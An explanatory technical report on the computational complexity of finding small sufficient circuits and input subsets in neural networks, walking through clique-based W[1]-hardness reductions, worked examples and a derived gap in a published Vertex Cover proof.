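# Explanation size as a parameter: why a bound on size does not make minimum sufficient circuits and input subsets easy to find

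## What is a small sufficient explanation, and what would an efficient search for one look like?

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple numerical units, called neurons, whose settings are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. People who rely on a network often want to know why it gave a particular output. Explainable AI mostly looks for the inputs responsible, such as the facts about an applicant that settled a loan refusal. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the network for the neurons and connections that carry out a behaviour, which together are called a circuit. Both fields commonly look for a sufficient explanation, meaning a set of inputs or neurons that fixes the output by itself. One always exists, because the set of all inputs qualifies and so does the set of all neurons, but only small ones are useful. Whether a computer can find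 a small one in reasonable time is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the running time they require.

### The network

The theorems concern a simple kind of network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which each neuron receives numbers only from the layer before it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, set out the version that later papers adopt. The inputs are zeros and ones. A hidden neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. The last neuron applies a step function, so that the network as a whole answers 0 or 1. (Papers differ on what the step does at exactly zero. In the examples below the output is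 1 only if the sum is above zero. A small shift of the last bias converts one convention into the other.)

Networks of this kind can compute logical operations. On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND, since the sum of the inputs exceeds n − 1 only when every input is 1. Barceló and colleagues use such operations to build, in polynomial time, an MLP equivalent to any given Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates). Hard questions about logic can therefore be restated as hard questions about networks. One reason for starting with MLPs is that they are also a component of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

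### Sufficient subsets and sufficient circuits

One small network, constructed here for illustration, is enough for the definitions. It has three inputs, four hidden neurons and one output neuron:

- a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂), c = ReLU(x₃)
- d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- output = 1 if 2a + b + c + d − 1 > 0, and 0 otherwise

Checking all eight possible inputs shows that the output is 1 exactly when x₁ is 1, or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Neuron d is active only when all three inputs are 1, and the output is 1 in that case anyway.

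For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. A *sufficient subset* for this input is a set of its features whose values force that output, whatever values the other features take. The set {x₁} is sufficient because the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. The set {x₂, x₃} is sufficient too. The set {x₂} is not, because the input (0, 1, 0) also has x₂ = 1 but gives output 0. Other names for a sufficient subset are "sufficient reason" and "local abductive explanation".

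{x₁} is *minimum* because no sufficient subset has fewer elements. {x₂, x₃} is only *subset-minimal*, since removing either element makes it insufficient but {x₁} is smaller. A search that starts from all three features and removes them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient, may end at either set, depending on the order in which it tries them.

A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that gives the network's output when run without the rest. The proofs use the definition in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), which keeps the chosen neurons and all connections among them and deletes everything else, so that a deleted neuron contributes nothing downstream. Input and output neurons always stay and count towards the size. On the input (1, 1, 1), the hidden neuron a is enough, since 2 − 1 is above zero.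 Together with the three inputs and the output neuron, it forms a minimum circuit of five neurons out of eight. Any two of b, c and d also work in place of a, and the resulting six-neuron circuits are subset-minimal.

All of these circuits are *local*, because they only have to agree with the network on one input. A *global* sufficient circuit must agree with it on every input, which requires a larger circuit here. Deleting neuron a changes the answer on (1, 0, 0), and deleting b or c changes it on (0, 1, 1). Only d can be deleted, so the smallest global circuit has seven of the eight neurons.

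Sufficiency means different things for circuits and for input subsets. On the input (0, 0, 0), the example network outputs 0. A circuit with no hidden neurons also outputs 0, because the sum is then −1. One run is enough to check this, since a local circuit only has to reproduce the output on that input with the rest of the network removed. A sufficient subset for the same output needs two features, x₁ and either x₂ or x₃, because fixing them must keep the output at 0 for every possible value of the remaining features.

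Minimality also behaves differently in the two settings. Adding a feature to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient, so to confirm that a subset is subset-minimal one need only try removing its elements one at a time. Adding a neuron to a sufficient circuit can break it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the consequences with a toy circuit of six components whose outputs combine by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component computes x₂, the second and third both compute x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always gives 0. Duplicates cancel, and the whole computes x₂. Four grades of minimality then come apart:

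| Grade | What it requires of a sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some one component breaks it | components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | components 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any components, singly or together, breaks it | components 2, 4 |
| Minimum ("cardinally minimal") | no sufficient circuit anywhere is smaller | component 1 |

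The second row is the treacherous one. No single component of {1, 2, 3} is dispensable, but 2 and 3 are dispensable as a pair. ("Locally minimal" has nothing to do with local sufficiency. All four example circuits agree with the toy model on every input.)

### Two questions with a number in them

Complexity theorists prefer problems with a yes-or-no answer, and they turn the search for a smallest set into one by adding a size limit.

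- **Sufficient subset.** Given a network, an input and a number k, does the output on that input have a sufficient subset of at most k features?
- **Sufficient circuit.** Given a network, an input and a number u, does the network contain a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on that input? The global version drops the particular input and asks for agreement on all of them.

Barceló and colleagues introduced the subset question for MLPs under the name Minimum Sufficient Reason, and Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit question Bounded Locally Sufficient Circuit. Both are yes-or-no questions. Finding a minimum set is at least as hard as answering the corresponding question, because anyone who could quickly find one could quickly answer the question by counting its elements and comparing the total with the bound.

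The limits k and u reflect a preference for small explanations that does not depend on this reformulation. As Barceló and colleagues point out, an explanation with fewer fixed features gives more information about the decision because it covers more of the possible inputs. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) gives the example of a declined loan that income and age alone account for. A list of forty features would be just as sufficient, but too long for people to read. The preference is at least as strong for circuits. Smaller circuits are generally considered more interpretable, a convention that Hadad and colleagues trace through much of the recent literature, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes circuit discovery as the attempt to identify minimal subnetworks that implement a behaviour. This rests on the idea that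 models implement their capabilities through small subnetworks, which Adolfi and colleagues, following earlier work, call the circuit hypothesis.

Finding a minimum sufficient circuit or input subset is hard in general, even when the limit on its size is small. If the hypothesis is right, a small explanation should be easier to find as well as to read, since someone who knows that ten neurons out of a thousand are enough seems to have only ten choices to make. Parameterized complexity theory studies whether small limits like this one make problems easier. The hardness result comes from that theory, and its sense of "hard" needs some explanation.

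### P, NP and coNP

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, that is, within about n^c steps, where c is a constant and n is the length of the input, here essentially the size of the network. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The local circuit problem is in NP because the circuit itself is the certificate, which an algorithm can check by counting the neurons, running the circuit once and comparing the outputs. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. One example is deciding whether a *given* set of features forces the output. A single setting of the free features that changes the output proves that the answer is "no", but proving a "yes" may require dealing with all the settings at once.

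A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Almost everyone in the field believes that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

The discussion below uses three NP-complete problems for comparison. The first two are about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them.

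- **Clique.** Does the graph have k vertices that are all joined to one another?
- **Dominating Set.** Does the graph have k vertices such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them?
- **Hitting Set.** Given a collection of sets, are there k elements that between them include at least one member of every set?

### What a small parameter can buy

In the definition of NP-hardness, k is just another part of the input, which can make a problem look harder than it is when k is tiny and the graph is huge. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with a fourth problem, Vertex Cover, which asks for k vertices that touch every edge. Like Clique, it is NP-complete. But if the chosen vertices do not yet touch some edge, at least one of that edge's two ends must be in the cover, so a search can try each end in turn and repeat. The search stops after k choices, so it explores at most 2^k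 branches, and its running time is proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. Nobody knows a comparable algorithm for Clique. The obvious method tries every set of k vertices. When k is small compared with the number of vertices n, there are about n^k / k! such sets, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. Dividing by k! makes the count much smaller than n^k, but k remains in the exponent of n.

For n = 1000 and k = 10, the number of sets to try is about 2.6 × 10^23. An algorithm that takes 2^k times n steps needs about a million. At a billion steps per second the second finishes in a millisecond and the first in something over eight million years. The gap also widens in a characteristic way:

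| n | k | Sets of size k | 2^k × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 5 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 32,000 |
| 1000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | about 1 million |
| 2000 | 10 | 2.8 × 10^26 | about 2 million |
| 1000 | 20 | 3.4 × 10^41 | about 1 billion |

Doubling the size of the network doubles the values in the last column but multiplies the number of sets by about a thousand, because that number grows as the tenth power of n.

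A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant and f may be any computable function. Because f can grow very fast, an FPT algorithm may still be impractical, but that growth depends only on k, not on the size of the network. The larger class XP allows time n^f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k but has an exponent that grows with k. The local circuit problem is in XP, because we can try every set of u neurons and run each once. The question about explanation size is therefore whether the problem is also in FPT, which would move the running time from the third column of the table to something like the fourth.

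### W[1], W[2] and the evidence for hardness

The classes W[1], W[2] and so on lie between FPT and XP. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, write the order as P ⊆ FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP, and theorists believe that each inclusion is strict. The W classes are formally defined through the problem of deciding whether a logic circuit can be made to output 1 by setting exactly k of its inputs to 1. They differ in how many layers of large gates (gates with no limit on their inputs) the circuit may have.

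Clique needs one such layer, a big AND that checks that no two chosen vertices lack an edge between them. Dominating Set needs two, because a big OR for each vertex checks that it or one of its neighbours is chosen, and a big AND combines the results. Clique is the standard complete problem for W[1], and Dominating Set and Hitting Set are the standard ones for W[2]. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique with k as the parameter, and a W[2]-hard problem is at least as hard as Dominating Set. Either kind of hardness is strong evidence that no FPT algorithm exists.

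One problem is "at least as hard" as another if there is a *parameterized reduction* from the other problem to it. The reduction turns each instance of the old problem, with parameter k, into an instance of the new one with the same answer. It must run in FPT time, and the new parameter k′ must be bounded by a function of k alone. This last condition matters most. For example, Dominating Set reduces to Hitting Set by forming, for every vertex, the set containing it and its neighbours. A choice of k vertices dominates the graph exactly when it hits all of these sets, so k′ = k and the reduction is valid.

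Clique can be reduced to Vertex Cover by swapping edges and non-edges, because k vertices form a clique in the original graph exactly when the other n − k vertices form a vertex cover in the new one. This is a valid polynomial-time reduction, but it fails as a parameterized reduction because the new parameter, n − k, grows with n. For n = 1000 and k = 10, the new parameter is 990, and the fast algorithm for Vertex Cover would need on the order of 2^990 steps. Any proof that small explanations are hard to find must therefore keep the explanation small while encoding the graph.

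Some problems are harder than any on the ladder. A problem is para-NP-hard, or para-coNP-hard, if it is already NP-hard, or coNP-hard, for some fixed value of the parameter. Such a problem is not even in XP unless P = NP. The textbook example is colouring the vertices of a graph with k colours so that neighbours differ, which is NP-hard for k = 3.

These hardness results are conditional, because W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[1], which is a conjecture. Adolfi and colleagues list it with P ≠ NP as one of two assumptions that have extensive theoretical and empirical support. It is the stronger of the two, because if P equalled NP, Clique would have a polynomial-time algorithm and W[1] would collapse into FPT. If the conjecture were false, that would undo every hardness result about explanation size that rests on the W classes, along with much of the rest of complexity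 theory.

### Who asked the question, and in what order

Researchers studied minimum sufficient input subsets before minimum sufficient circuits. In 2020 Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. One of their test questions, for decision diagrams, single-layer perceptrons and MLPs, was finding a minimum sufficient subset of the input. They applied parameterized complexity to a different question, finding the smallest number of input flips that changes the output, to separate shallow networks from deep ones. They left the search for parameters that govern difficulty in practice to later work.

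In 2023, Ordyniak and colleagues published what they described as the first study of the complexity of computing small anchors, with explanation size as a central parameter. They treated the model as a black box and worked from a table of examples it had already classified. An anchor is a set of features chosen so that every example in the table with a different classification differs from the example being explained on at least one of those features. This is a weaker requirement than sufficiency, because an anchor has to hold only against the recorded examples, not against all possible inputs.

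A year later, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024), presented at the KR conference, assumed full access to the model and analysed decision trees, rule lists, random forests and Boolean circuits. The extended version of 2025, whose first part covers trees and rules, counts 2,304 combinations of problem and parameter. In this work, a "global" explanation is a partial assignment that forces a class without reference to any particular example, such as "x₁ = 1" in the small network above. The analysis does not include neural networks, but hardness for Boolean circuits carries over to them, because whether a subset is sufficient depends only on the function computed, and any Boolean circuit can be converted into an equivalent MLP in polynomial time.

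Complexity results for circuits came later than those for input subsets. A 2020 thesis by Bernardo Subercaseaux, one of Barceló's co-authors, listed the complexity of questions about circuits inside networks as an open problem, and the only earlier analysis concerned abstract biological networks. Adolfi and colleagues filled much of this gap with a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It covers local and global sufficient circuits, along with several related kinds of circuit, and treats the size of the requested circuit as one parameter among many. Hadad and colleagues have since adopted its notion of quasi-minimality, added the two intermediate grades, and built search algorithms that use neural-network verification software to certify that a circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, across a continuous region of inputs.

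## Why is it hard to find a small circuit that reproduces an output on its own?

A proposed local circuit can be checked by running it once, so any difficulty must lie in choosing the neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this choice is hard by turning any graph into a network whose small sufficient circuits correspond exactly to the graph's cliques. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore find cliques just as fast, and no fast method for finding cliques is known.

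### From a graph to a network

Start from an instance of Clique, that is, a graph and a number k. Write m for the number of pairs among k vertices, so m = k(k−1)/2. The network built from the graph has four layers:

- **Input.** One neuron with bias 0.
- **Vertices.** One neuron for each vertex of the graph, with bias 0. Each receives the input with weight 1.
- **Edges.** One neuron for each edge, with bias −1. Each receives the outputs of its two endpoints with weight 1.
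- **Output.** One neuron with bias −(m − 1), which receives every edge neuron with weight 1.

All other connections have weight 0. The input is the single bit 1, and the circuit may have at most u = m + k + 2 neurons.

On this input every vertex neuron outputs 1. An edge neuron adds up its two endpoints and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if both endpoints are in the circuit and 0 if either is missing. The output neuron adds up the active edge neurons and subtracts m − 1. Its sum is above zero exactly when at least m edge neurons are active. (If a sum of exactly zero gave output 1, the bias would have to be −m.)

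The whole network therefore outputs 1 if the graph has at least m edges. The published proof does not address graphs with fewer edges, and the construction fails for them. The network then outputs 0, and so does a circuit made of only the input and output neurons. That circuit is well within the size budget, so the answer to the circuit problem is "yes" even though the graph has no clique of size k. Counting the edges first fixes this, though this fix is derived here and is not in the paper. If there are fewer than m edges, the answer to the clique question is "no", and the reduction can return any fixed circuit problem whose answer is also "no". The rest of the argument assumes that the graph has at least m edges and that k is at least 3, since a clique of one or two vertices is trivial to find.

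### Why a small circuit must be a clique

If the graph has a clique of k vertices, then some circuit within the budget reproduces the network's output. This circuit consists of the input neuron, the output neuron, the k vertex neurons for the clique and the m edge neurons for the pairs among them. It has m + k + 2 neurons, which is exactly the budget. Each edge neuron in the circuit outputs 1 because the neurons for both its endpoints are also in the circuit. The output neuron therefore computes m − (m − 1) = 1, which is also the output of the whole network.

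For the other direction, suppose some circuit of at most m + k + 2 neurons outputs 1. Two of these are the input and output neurons, so at most m + k are vertex or edge neurons. The output neuron needs at least m active edge neurons, which leaves at most k vertex neurons. An edge neuron is active only if both of its endpoints are in the circuit, and v vertices have at most v(v−1)/2 edges among them. The circuit therefore needs at least k vertices to have m = k(k−1)/2 active edges.

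So it has exactly k vertex neurons and exactly m edge neurons. Since k vertices have only m pairs, each pair must be joined by an edge, and the k vertices form a clique.

The argument depends on the size of the budget, because a larger one would allow a circuit with m edges scattered over many vertices, and a smaller one would exclude even a clique. This kind of counting argument is standard. Marx (2014), in *W[1]-hardness*, a set of lecture slides on such proofs, uses it for the problem of finding k vertices whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the graph's vertices. In his construction, deleting k vertices cuts off enough of the graph only if all k(k−1)/2 pairs among them are joined.

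### A network of ten neurons

This example and its counts are this report's own, not the paper's. A graph has vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 and edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, and k = 3. Its only clique of three vertices is {1, 2, 3}. The network has ten neurons, with one for the input, four for the vertices, four for the edges and one for the output. Here m = 3, so the output neuron has bias −2 and the budget is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

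| Vertex neurons kept | Edge neurons kept | Circuit size | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12, 13, 23, 34 | 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12, 13, 23 | 8 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 13, 34 | 7 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13, 34 | 8 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 13, 23, 34 | 9 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

The circuit for {1, 3, 4} fails because the graph has no edge 14. It uses only seven neurons, which leaves room for an eighth, but adding one does not help. Adding vertex 2 gives the circuit in the fourth row, and adding edge neuron 12 without vertex 2 adds a neuron that outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Of the 28 ways to delete two of the eight hidden neurons, only deleting vertex 4 and edge 34 leaves a circuit that still outputs 1.

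The last row shows how a search can miss the minimum circuit. Suppose it removes neurons one at a time, starting with edge 12. The remaining edges 13, 23 and 34 are still enough, but now all three are needed, along with their four endpoints. The search stops at nine neurons, with a circuit that is subset-minimal but not minimum. If it had removed edge 34 or vertex 4 first, it would have reached the clique.

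The same holds for larger graphs. A sufficient circuit always needs m active edge neurons, so the only way to make it smaller is to choose edges that share endpoints. Each active edge neuron adds 1 to the output neuron's sum, whether or not it belongs to a clique, so ranking the edge neurons by their contributions doesn't help find edges that share endpoints.

### What stays small when the graph grows

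Since a computer can build the network in polynomial time, the reduction shows that the local circuit problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness alone would leave open whether the problem becomes easy when the circuit is small. The reduction also shows that it does not, because the budget, k(k−1)/2 + k + 2, depends only on k.

For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 20,000 edges, the network has 21,002 neurons. Finding a clique of ten vertices then means finding a circuit of 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons, about 0.27% of the network. If the graph doubles in size, the network roughly doubles too, but the size limit stays at 57 because it depends only on the clique size k. An algorithm that found circuits of u neurons in time f(u) · n^c could therefore solve Clique in time g(k) · n^c, for some other function g, which would make Clique fixed-parameter tractable. Since Clique is W[1]-hard, the circuit problem is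 also W[1]-hard in u.

Most textbook proofs of NP-hardness would fail at this step because they represent every vertex or edge of a graph by a small structure, and the solution to the new problem has to include a piece of each. Marx points out that this approach usually fails for parameterized reductions because the parameter then grows with the graph. The clique network also has a neuron for every vertex and every edge, but only the neurons kept in the circuit count toward its size.

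Other hardness proofs also use a parameter that counts both vertices and edges. One of Marx's examples is Odd Set, which asks for at most k elements such that every set in a given collection contains an odd number of them. His first attempt at a proof has elements only for vertices, and it has trouble ruling out particular pairs. The working version adds elements for edges, which raises the parameter from k to k + k(k−1)/2. The size bound for the circuit is this number plus two, for the input and output neurons.

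### Twelve quantities that do not help

Circuit size is only one of the things that might be small in practice. A network might also be shallow, or its weights might be simple. Adolfi and colleagues consider seven such quantities, each measured once for the whole network and once for the requested circuit, which makes fourteen parameters. In the clique network they take these values:

| Quantity | Whole network | Requested circuit |
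|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 4 |
| Input neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | k(k−1)/2 − 1 | k(k−1)/2 − 1 |
| Widest layer | grows with the graph | k(k−1)/2 |
| Neurons in total | vertices + edges + 2 | k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 |

Twelve of the fourteen parameters are constants or depend only on k, so the circuit problem is W[1]-hard even when parameterized by all twelve together.

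If the problem is hard for a group of parameters, it is also hard for every smaller group drawn from it, because a fixed-parameter algorithm for the smaller group would also work for the larger one. The single reduction therefore covers all 4,095 non-empty subsets of the twelve parameters. It does not cover the width of the whole network or its total number of neurons, and bounding these makes a difference, as a later section explains.

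Adolfi and colleagues call it counterintuitive that depth matters so little, and they conclude that keeping models shallow does not remove the hardness. The clique network has only two hidden layers. Its weights are all 0 or 1, so restricting a network to very coarse weights would not remove the hardness either. Its input is a single bit, so the hardness does not come from a complicated input.

The proof also covers several versions of the small-circuit problem. No sufficient circuit in the clique network has fewer than u neurons, so every sufficient circuit with at most u neurons has exactly u and is subset-minimal. Finding a minimum circuit is no easier, because counting its neurons would reveal whether the graph has a clique of size k. The count equals u if the graph has such a clique and exceeds u if it does not.

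### Agreement on every input

The clique network has only one input neuron, so a globally sufficient circuit has to match it on only two inputs, 0 and 1. On input 0, every vertex neuron outputs 0, so every edge neuron computes ReLU(−1) = 0. The output neuron's sum is then −(m − 1), which is below zero, so the network outputs 0.

Every circuit inside the network does the same, since deleting neurons cannot make a sum with no positive terms positive. A circuit that agrees with the network on input 1 therefore agrees on both inputs. The local and global questions have the same answer for this network, and Adolfi and colleagues reuse the construction unchanged to prove that the global problem is W[1]-hard in the same twelve parameters.

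Checking a global circuit takes two runs here, so the hardness again comes entirely from choosing the neurons. In general, a network with many input neurons has far too many inputs to try one by one, but this proof does not use that separate difficulty.

The behaviour on input 0 also bears on a common objection to deleting neurons. Deletion has the same effect as what Hadad and colleagues call zero-patching, in which the neurons outside the circuit stay fixed at 0. Critics find that value arbitrary, because a network in normal use may never produce it. In the clique network every hidden neuron does output 0 on one of the two possible inputs, so the hardness does not depend on an unnatural value. (The paper does not make this point, which follows from the construction.)

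### Counting the circuits

A small circuit is a less satisfying explanation if the network contains many others of the same size that also reproduce the output. In the example graph, adding an edge between vertices 1 and 4 creates a second clique, {1, 3, 4}, and therefore a second circuit of eight neurons that reproduces the output equally well. An analyst could find out how many alternatives a circuit has by counting such circuits exactly.

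The clique network shows that counting the sufficient circuits within the budget is also hard. These circuits correspond one-to-one with cliques of size k, so there are equally many of each. A reduction that preserves the number of solutions is called parsimonious. *W[1]* has a counterpart for counting problems, #W[1], which *A Fixed-Parameter Perspective on #BIS* (2017) defines as the parameterized counting problems that have a parsimonious reduction to counting k-cliques. A #W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as counting k-cliques with k as the parameter.

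Adolfi and colleagues conclude that counting sufficient circuits of bounded size is #W[1]-hard, both locally and globally. Some counting problems are fixed-parameter tractable, and *Parameterized Valiant's Classes* (2019) gives counting vertex covers of size k as the classic example. The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] already rules out fixed-parameter tractability for #W[1]-hard problems, because it implies FPT ≠ #W[1], as *Parameterizing the Permanent* (2015) notes.

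### A second proof, from Vertex Cover

Adolfi and colleagues give another proof that the local problem is NP-hard, by reduction from Vertex Cover. This proof does not address circuit size, and it depends on a detail in the definition of a circuit.

The network now has five layers. The input neuron feeds one NOT neuron for each vertex. Each edge has an AND neuron, which receives the NOT neurons of its two endpoints, and a NOT neuron, which receives the AND neuron. The output neuron is an AND of all the edge NOT neurons. On input 1, the vertex neurons and edge AND neurons output 0, so the edge NOT neurons and the network output 1. The budget is 2|E| + k + 2, where |E| is the number of edges. The intention is that a circuit must keep the input neuron, the output neuron and both neurons of every edge, and that the remaining k places must hold a vertex cover.

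This budget grows with the graph. With 20,000 edges and k = 10 it is 40,012 neurons, compared with 57 for a ten-vertex clique in the other network. An algorithm that is fast only for small circuits would not help here, so the reduction cannot rule out such an algorithm. It could not do so even if the budget stayed small, because Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable and a reduction proves W[1]-hardness only if it starts from a W[1]-hard problem.

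### Does the second proof need connected circuits?

According to the proof, each edge AND neuron in a sufficient circuit must be connected to at least one vertex neuron. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a circuit. In the appendix, which contains the proofs, Adolfi and colleagues allow any set of neurons that includes the input and output neurons, but in the main text they describe sufficient circuits as sets of neurons "connected end-to-end". The following check is a derivation that no source reports.

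Under the appendix definition, the claim is false. A NOT neuron has bias 1, so it outputs 1 when nothing feeds into it. If we delete all the vertex neurons and edge AND neurons, each edge NOT neuron still outputs 1, and the output neuron computes |E| − (|E| − 1) = 1. The remaining circuit reproduces the network's output with |E| + 2 neurons, which is always within the budget, even if the graph has no vertex cover of size k.

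The four-vertex graph from before is a counterexample. Its network has 4 + 8 + 2 = 14 neurons. No single vertex touches all four edges, so for k = 1 the answer to Vertex Cover is "no". The circuit budget is 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 neurons. But the input neuron, the output neuron and the four edge NOT neurons form a sufficient circuit of six neurons, which is within the budget, so the answer to the circuit question is "yes".

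The proof needs every kept neuron except the input to have an incoming connection from another kept neuron. Connections of weight 0 must not count, because the definition of the network nominally links every neuron to all those in the next layer. Requiring only some path from input to output is not enough. In the example, adding vertex neuron 1 and the AND neuron of edge 12 creates such a path, and the resulting eight-neuron circuit still outputs 1.

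With that condition, the argument works. The output neuron needs all |E| edge NOT neurons, each of these needs its AND neuron, and each AND neuron needs at least one endpoint. This leaves room for at most k vertex neurons, which form a vertex cover. "Connected end-to-end" can be read as requiring this condition, if it means that every neuron in the circuit lies on a path from input to output.

The clique proof holds under all of these definitions. Its hidden neurons have biases of 0 or −1 and no negative incoming weights, so they stay inactive unless they receive an active input. The circuits it builds from cliques are also connected in the strictest sense, since every kept vertex neuron receives the input and feeds a kept edge neuron. The gap therefore affects neither the W[1]-hardness nor the NP-hardness of finding a small circuit.

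Other results do depend on the Vertex Cover network. One concerns approximation, the subject of a later section. Another is the claim that counting *all* subset-minimal local circuits, with no limit on size, is #P-complete. (#P is the class of problems that involve counting the certificates of an NP problem.) The proof matches these circuits with the subset-minimal vertex covers of the graph. The match fails under the appendix definition, because every sufficient circuit contains the input neuron, the output neuron and all the edge NOT neurons, and these neurons alone form a sufficient circuit. The network then has exactly one subset-minimal circuit, whatever the graph.

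The paper's global version of the Vertex Cover proof has the same gap. The proof enlarges the graph so that any cover of the permitted size must contain both ends of one particular edge, which is meant to make the circuit output 0 on input 0. But a circuit can also do this if it keeps the edge NOT neurons and adds the AND neuron and two vertex neurons of any one edge. On input 0, that edge's NOT neuron outputs 0 and so does the circuit, while on input 1 the circuit still outputs 1. This circuit has |E′| + 5 neurons, where |E′| is the number of edges in the enlarged graph, so its size again doesn't depend on how many vertices a cover needs.

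## Why is it hard to find a few inputs that settle the output?

A subset of the input features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the output whatever values the other features take, so checking even one subset can mean considering an enormous number of inputs. This check is intractable for networks in general, as the next section explains, but quick for a finite table of recorded decisions, for monotone models and for decision trees. A smallest subset is still hard to find in all three, so the difficulty there must lie in choosing the features. Most of the proofs reduce from Hitting Set, the problem of finding k elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection.

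### A table of past decisions

Suppose a bank's model has declined applicant 0, and the only evidence about the model is a list of its other decisions. The table below is an invented example.

| Applicant | Income | Age | Home | Job | Decision | Differs from applicant 0 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | under 30 | rents | new | declined | |
| 1 | high | under 30 | owns | new | accepted | income, home |
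| 2 | high | under 30 | rents | long-held | accepted | income, job |
| 3 | low | over 30 | owns | new | accepted | age, home |
| 4 | low | over 30 | rents | long-held | accepted | age, job |
| 5 | low | under 30 | owns | long-held | declined | home, job |

An anchor for applicant 0 is a set of features such that no accepted applicant matches applicant 0 on all of them. Applicant 1 differs from applicant 0 only in income and home, so every anchor must include at least one of those two features. Applicants 2, 3 and 4 each add a similar requirement. The anchors are exactly the sets that contain at least one feature from each of {income, home}, {income, job}, {age, home} and {age, job}. No single feature is enough, and of the six possible pairs, only {income, age} and {home, job} are anchors.

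Applicant 5 was also declined, so it adds no constraint, but it helps compare the two anchors. The *coverage* of an anchor is the number of other examples with the same label that match the explained example on all the anchor's features. Applicant 5 matches applicant 0 on income and age, so {income, age} has coverage 1, while {home, job} has coverage 0. Ordyniak and colleagues (2023) ask for an anchor with at most k features and coverage at least c.

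Their setting allows any whole-number feature values and more than two labels, but neither changes the problem. They replace each entry with 0 if it matches the example being explained and with 1 if it does not, and merge all the other labels into one. This leaves the anchors unchanged, because an anchor depends only on where the examples differ.

A hardness proof needs the opposite translation, from Hitting Set to anchors. Given a collection of sets, Ordyniak and colleagues create one feature for each element and one example for each set. Each example has the value 1 on its set's members and 0 elsewhere. They give these examples one label and the all-zero example the other. An anchor for the all-zero example must then include a member of every set, so the anchors are exactly the hitting sets. The size limit k is the same in both problems, so finding a small anchor is W[2]-hard in k, even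 with no coverage requirement.

The problem is in XP, because one can try every set of k features and compare each with the whole table. With |F| features and |E| examples, this takes time proportional to |F|^k · |E| · k. For 100 features and 10,000 examples, finding an anchor of five features takes up to about 4 × 10^12 comparisons, or roughly an hour at a billion per second, while finding one of ten features takes up to about 1.7 × 10^18, or 55 years. The problem remains W[2]-hard even when the required coverage is treated as a second parameter.

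An anchor can fail on an applicant who is not in the table. If the table listed every possible input, its anchors would be sufficient subsets. The equivalence with Hitting Set would still hold, because a subset is sufficient exactly when, for every input that gives a different output, it includes at least one feature on which that input differs from the one being explained. For n binary features, this table would have 2^n rows, too many to write out. A network of modest size can still represent such a table, so the same kind of hardness proof works for networks.

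### The clique network with vertices as inputs

The clique network from the previous section had a single input bit, which fed one neuron for every vertex. To prove hardness for input subsets, Adolfi and colleagues remove that bit and make the vertex neurons the inputs. The rest of the network is unchanged, so an edge neuron is active only if both its endpoints are 1, and the output is 1 only if at least m = k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active. The input to be explained has every vertex at 1, and the question is whether k features are enough to force the output to be 1.

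Suppose we fix k vertices at 1. The worst case is when all the other vertices are 0, because then only edges between two fixed vertices stay active. The output is still 1 only if there are at least m such edges, which means that every pair of fixed vertices is joined, so the k vertices form a clique. Conversely, if they form a clique, their m edge neurons stay active whatever values the other inputs take, and the output stays 1 because no connection has a negative weight that could cancel them.

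In the earlier four-vertex graph with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, the set {1, 2, 3} is sufficient because it keeps three edge neurons active. The set {1, 3, 4} keeps only two, so the output can fall to 0. (The precaution about graphs with fewer than m edges, derived for the circuit proof, applies here too.)

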